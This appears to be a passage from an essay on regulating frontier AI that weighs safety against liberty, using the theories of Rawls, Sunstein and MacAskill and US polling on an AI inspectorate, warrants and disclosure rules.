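Ruth would reject the safeguard that gives up a lot of protection, because she thinks it loses more than it gains. Paul would welcome it but still vote against the inspectorate. Both prefer the safeguard that gives up little protection to having no safeguard, and with it Paul would vote for the inspectorate. So people who disagree about *a* will also disagree about which safeguards are worth the protection they give up, and a compromise halfway between their positions may satisfy neither.

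### Could evidence settle it?

Ruth and Paul disagree about a fact that hardly anyone could check. Suppose each of the world's roughly 200 countries set up the same inspectorate, and observers could always tell when one had caused a dictatorship. The chance that none would cause one is 67% if Ruth is right and 20% if Paul is. So even if no country's inspectorate led to a dictatorship, that result would be only about three times as likely on Ruth's estimate as on Paul's.

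In practice they have to argue from cases like Section 702, where Ruth can point to the eventual drop in the FBI's searches and Paul to how long it took. Their values may also affect how they read the evidence. In experiments that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2011, people were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert if he took the side their cultural outlook favoured. So someone who already dislikes state power may be quicker to believe a high estimate of *a*, and someone who already fears AI may be quicker to believe a high estimate of *r*.

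### What the formula leaves out

A follower of Nozick wouldn't use the formula, because he doesn't weigh side constraints against other considerations. Entering a rights violation as a large *L* doesn't capture his view, because a large enough *r* would still outweigh it. An infinite *L* is too strict, because it would rule out any action with even the smallest chance of a violation.

The formula also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) raised this problem for utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare. He argued that suppressing some people's basic liberties might turn out to be the best way to achieve it.

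The formula also omits domination in the republican sense. Domination begins as soon as officials hold an unchecked power, however well they behave, so it isn't part of *a*. But republicans object to unchecked companies as well, so the omission doesn't clearly favour either side.

Another omission is distrust of whoever supplies the numbers. Developers profit from a low estimate of *r*, and a safety agency gets a larger budget from a high one. Comparing only the worst outcomes doesn't settle the question for someone who trusts none of these sources, because catastrophe and despotism are both possible with or without the inspectorate. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the risk either, because doing nothing also has consequences.

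Finally, *C*, *D* and *L* may have no common unit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that people value different goods in different ways and that ranking them on one scale distorts them. This is a good reason to treat the $300 billion figure with caution. But legislators still have to choose, and a vote for or against an inspectorate implies some trade-off between safety and liberty, even if nobody states it.

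### An agreement that survives a change of power

Rawls looked for a way for people with opposed religions and philosophies to share fair political institutions. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same political principles for its own moral reasons. In his example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a general theory of how to live. A third person has no wider theory but thinks the political values are normally important enough by themselves.

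Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it benefits from it, like a treaty between hostile states. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought a ruler should suppress false religion. If they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win. His test is whether a group would keep supporting the principles if it became dominant.

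Many compromises on AI might fail this test. Suppose supporters of an inspectorate accept a rule that officials need a warrant to read prompts, but only because they need a few more votes. If they gained those votes at the next election, they would have no reason to keep the rule. It would be safer if they also believed that people are entitled to private conversations. The principle that nobody should hold power over AI that others can't challenge or remove has better prospects. A safety advocate, a republican and an anti-authoritarian could each accept it on moral grounds and apply it to companies as well as officials.

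Rawls doesn't claim that such a consensus is always possible. He was also writing about a society's basic institutions and expected people to keep arguing about policies such as the use of nuclear weapons. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is surely a policy of that kind.

AI raises a further difficulty for his account. He thought an agreement on principles would be worthless unless people also agreed on how to judge evidence, and he wanted public argument to rest on common sense and uncontroversial science. Estimates of *r* and *a* are neither common sense nor uncontroversial, so Ruth and Paul could share every principle in the constitution and still have no accepted way to decide whether an inspectorate complies with it.

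### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

Sunstein noticed that people who disagree about principles often agree on particular cases, whereas Rawls hoped for the reverse. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want to keep ecosystems stable, or think an obscure plant might provide a medicine.

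He describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission had to set punishments for federal crimes. They couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and they lacked the evidence to set each sentence by how much crime it would deter. So they started from the average sentences judges had given in the past.

Location checks for exported chips, which a House committee approved unanimously, could attract this kind of agreement. One supporter might want to slow China's military, another might want to know where dangerous training could happen, and a privacy advocate might accept the checks because they reveal so little. None of them has to estimate *a*. Whistleblower protections could attract it too, since they help expose both reckless companies and abusive officials.

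Sunstein acknowledges that people can agree on a bad rule and that following past practice can perpetuate old prejudices. With frontier AI, legislators also have little past practice to copy. He notes that when an agreement rests on a vague phrase such as "reasonable" or "margin of safety", people who took no part in it have to work out what it means. Ruth and Paul could both agree to the SAFE AI Act's promise of "due process" and then find that an official had settled everything they disagreed about.

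Sunstein also thinks these agreements make defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world" and may win another time. That is reassuring about most laws, but it can't reassure an anti-authoritarian who fears that a new power will prevent any later win, or a safety advocate who fears extinction. Sunstein's method suits measures that the next legislature can reverse, which is a reason to start with those.

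### Acting while unsure which view is right

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses what people who aren't committed to any of these views should do. Its default method is to estimate how likely each moral theory is to be right, multiply that by how strongly the theory favours each option (the option's "choiceworthiness"), add up the results for each option, and choose the one with the highest total.

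Suppose an official is 70% confident that she should judge an inspection by expected harm, and 30% confident in a rights-based view that forbids it. On an invented scale, doing nothing scores 0 on both views. The inspection scores +10 on the expected-harm view and −20 on the rights-based view. Its total, weighted by her confidence in each view, is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so she should go ahead. If the rights-based score is −30, the total is −2 and she shouldn't.

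Now suppose she can compensate the company. This lowers the expected-harm score slightly, to +9, and improves the rights-based score from −30 to −5. The total becomes 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 5 = +4.8. Although she thinks Nozick is probably wrong, she has a good reason to pay the compensation he would demand. The same reasoning supports warrants, deletion dates and prompt appeals when they reduce safety only slightly. It should also make a hesitant libertarian more willing to accept a narrow inspection if the danger is great.

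MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue against two alternatives that ignore the stakes. Under "My Favorite Theory", a person follows the theory she finds most likely. Under "My Favorite Option", she does whatever is most likely to be right. These rules can conflict. If she gives 40% to a theory that requires the inspection and 30% each to two theories that forbid it, she should inspect under the first rule but not under the second, because there is a 60% chance that inspecting is wrong.

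The hard part of applying the default rule is setting the scale. Neither theory determines whether breaking a side constraint should count as −20 or −30 in units of expected harm, and the difference reversed the official's decision. MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories only rank the options, without specifying how much better one is than another, and for those they draw on voting theory. They also discuss fanaticism, where a theory that treats some wrong as infinitely bad determines the result even if the official gives that theory a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

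This method also guides only one person's decision, so it doesn't produce agreement between people. A citizen who would say 20% isn't bound by the official's 70%, and someone who is certain that Nozick was right has no uncertainty to act on.

### What surveys find

American surveys suggest that regulating AI divides the parties less than one might expect. In a nationally representative poll, 58% said the government should strictly regulate AI, and party had no significant effect on support after controlling for race, education, ideology and other characteristics (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports another national poll, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers 1,000 likely voters in Georgia.

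The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asks more specific questions. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults from online panels read arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Its *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds results for competitive states and districts. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules.

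| What people were asked to support | Source and date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict government regulation of AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 54% | 66% |
| Tests that AI used for important decisions must pass before general use | Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | 84% | 81% |
| Telling the government, on request, how a company trained its AI | Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | 77% | 76% |
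| Regulating AI | Axios, March 2026 | 61% | 56% |
| A "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | Star-Telegram, June 2026 | 64% | 76% |
| A federal agency to "monitor new AI programs" and enforce rules | Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | 79% | 85% |
| More regulation by the US government instead of by the companies themselves | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 61% | 82% |

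None of these questions mentions counting chips or checking who rents them. The agency in the July 2026 question would monitor AI programs, which could mean anything from reading published test results to inspecting data centres. Two questions come close to licensing. In the 2025 survey, people were told that a program that failed its tests "would not be approved for general use", but the question was about AI that decides things like loans, jobs and benefits. The AI Policy Institute asked about the most advanced models, but the reported wording doesn't specify whether a model that did badly in the review could still go on sale.

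The 2025 survey is the most useful for judging how people respond to the liberty objections. The argument that testing would give federal bureaucrats "excessive power" convinced 69% of respondents at least somewhat, but 79% still favoured the tests, so at least 48% were both convinced by the argument and in favour of testing. On disclosure, 66% found merit in the argument that the government should go to a judge before searching a company's property, but 74% still favoured the proposal. Most of these people seem to treat state power as a drawback to weigh against a policy's benefits, as Ruth and Paul do, rather than as a violation that rules the policy out.

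The surveys also allow a rough version of Rawls's test. According to the University of Maryland, 72% supported disclosure in 2024, under President Biden, and 74% in 2025, under President Trump. Overall support was nearly the same under both presidents, though opposite shifts in the two parties could have cancelled out.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) examined why people support regulating AI. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while left-right ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals. Putting safety ahead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four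 times the effect of giving authority to governments instead of companies.

This suggests that, among the public, the disagreement is more about *r* than about basic values. But a left-right scale is a poor measure of the views in question, since libertarians and supporters of a strong police force may both call themselves right-wing. Other researchers have also found that values have more influence. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that ideology and trust in institutions help determine whether people see regulation as protective or burdensome.

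Party differences are larger when a question involves other countries or the pace of AI. In a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. Yet the Program for Public Consultation found large majorities of both parties for a treaty on large-scale AI, so the answers may depend heavily on the wording. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think so, but that most in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control.

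Many of the same voters doubt that the government will do this well. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% trust the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% have little or no trust in it. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* finds Republicans divided and Democrats and independents mostly sceptical. Somebody who expects officials to be incompetent should lower *r*, and somebody who expects them to abuse their power should raise *a*. A question about trust doesn't separate these concerns, even though better engineers might satisfy the first person, while the second would want oversight by a judge.
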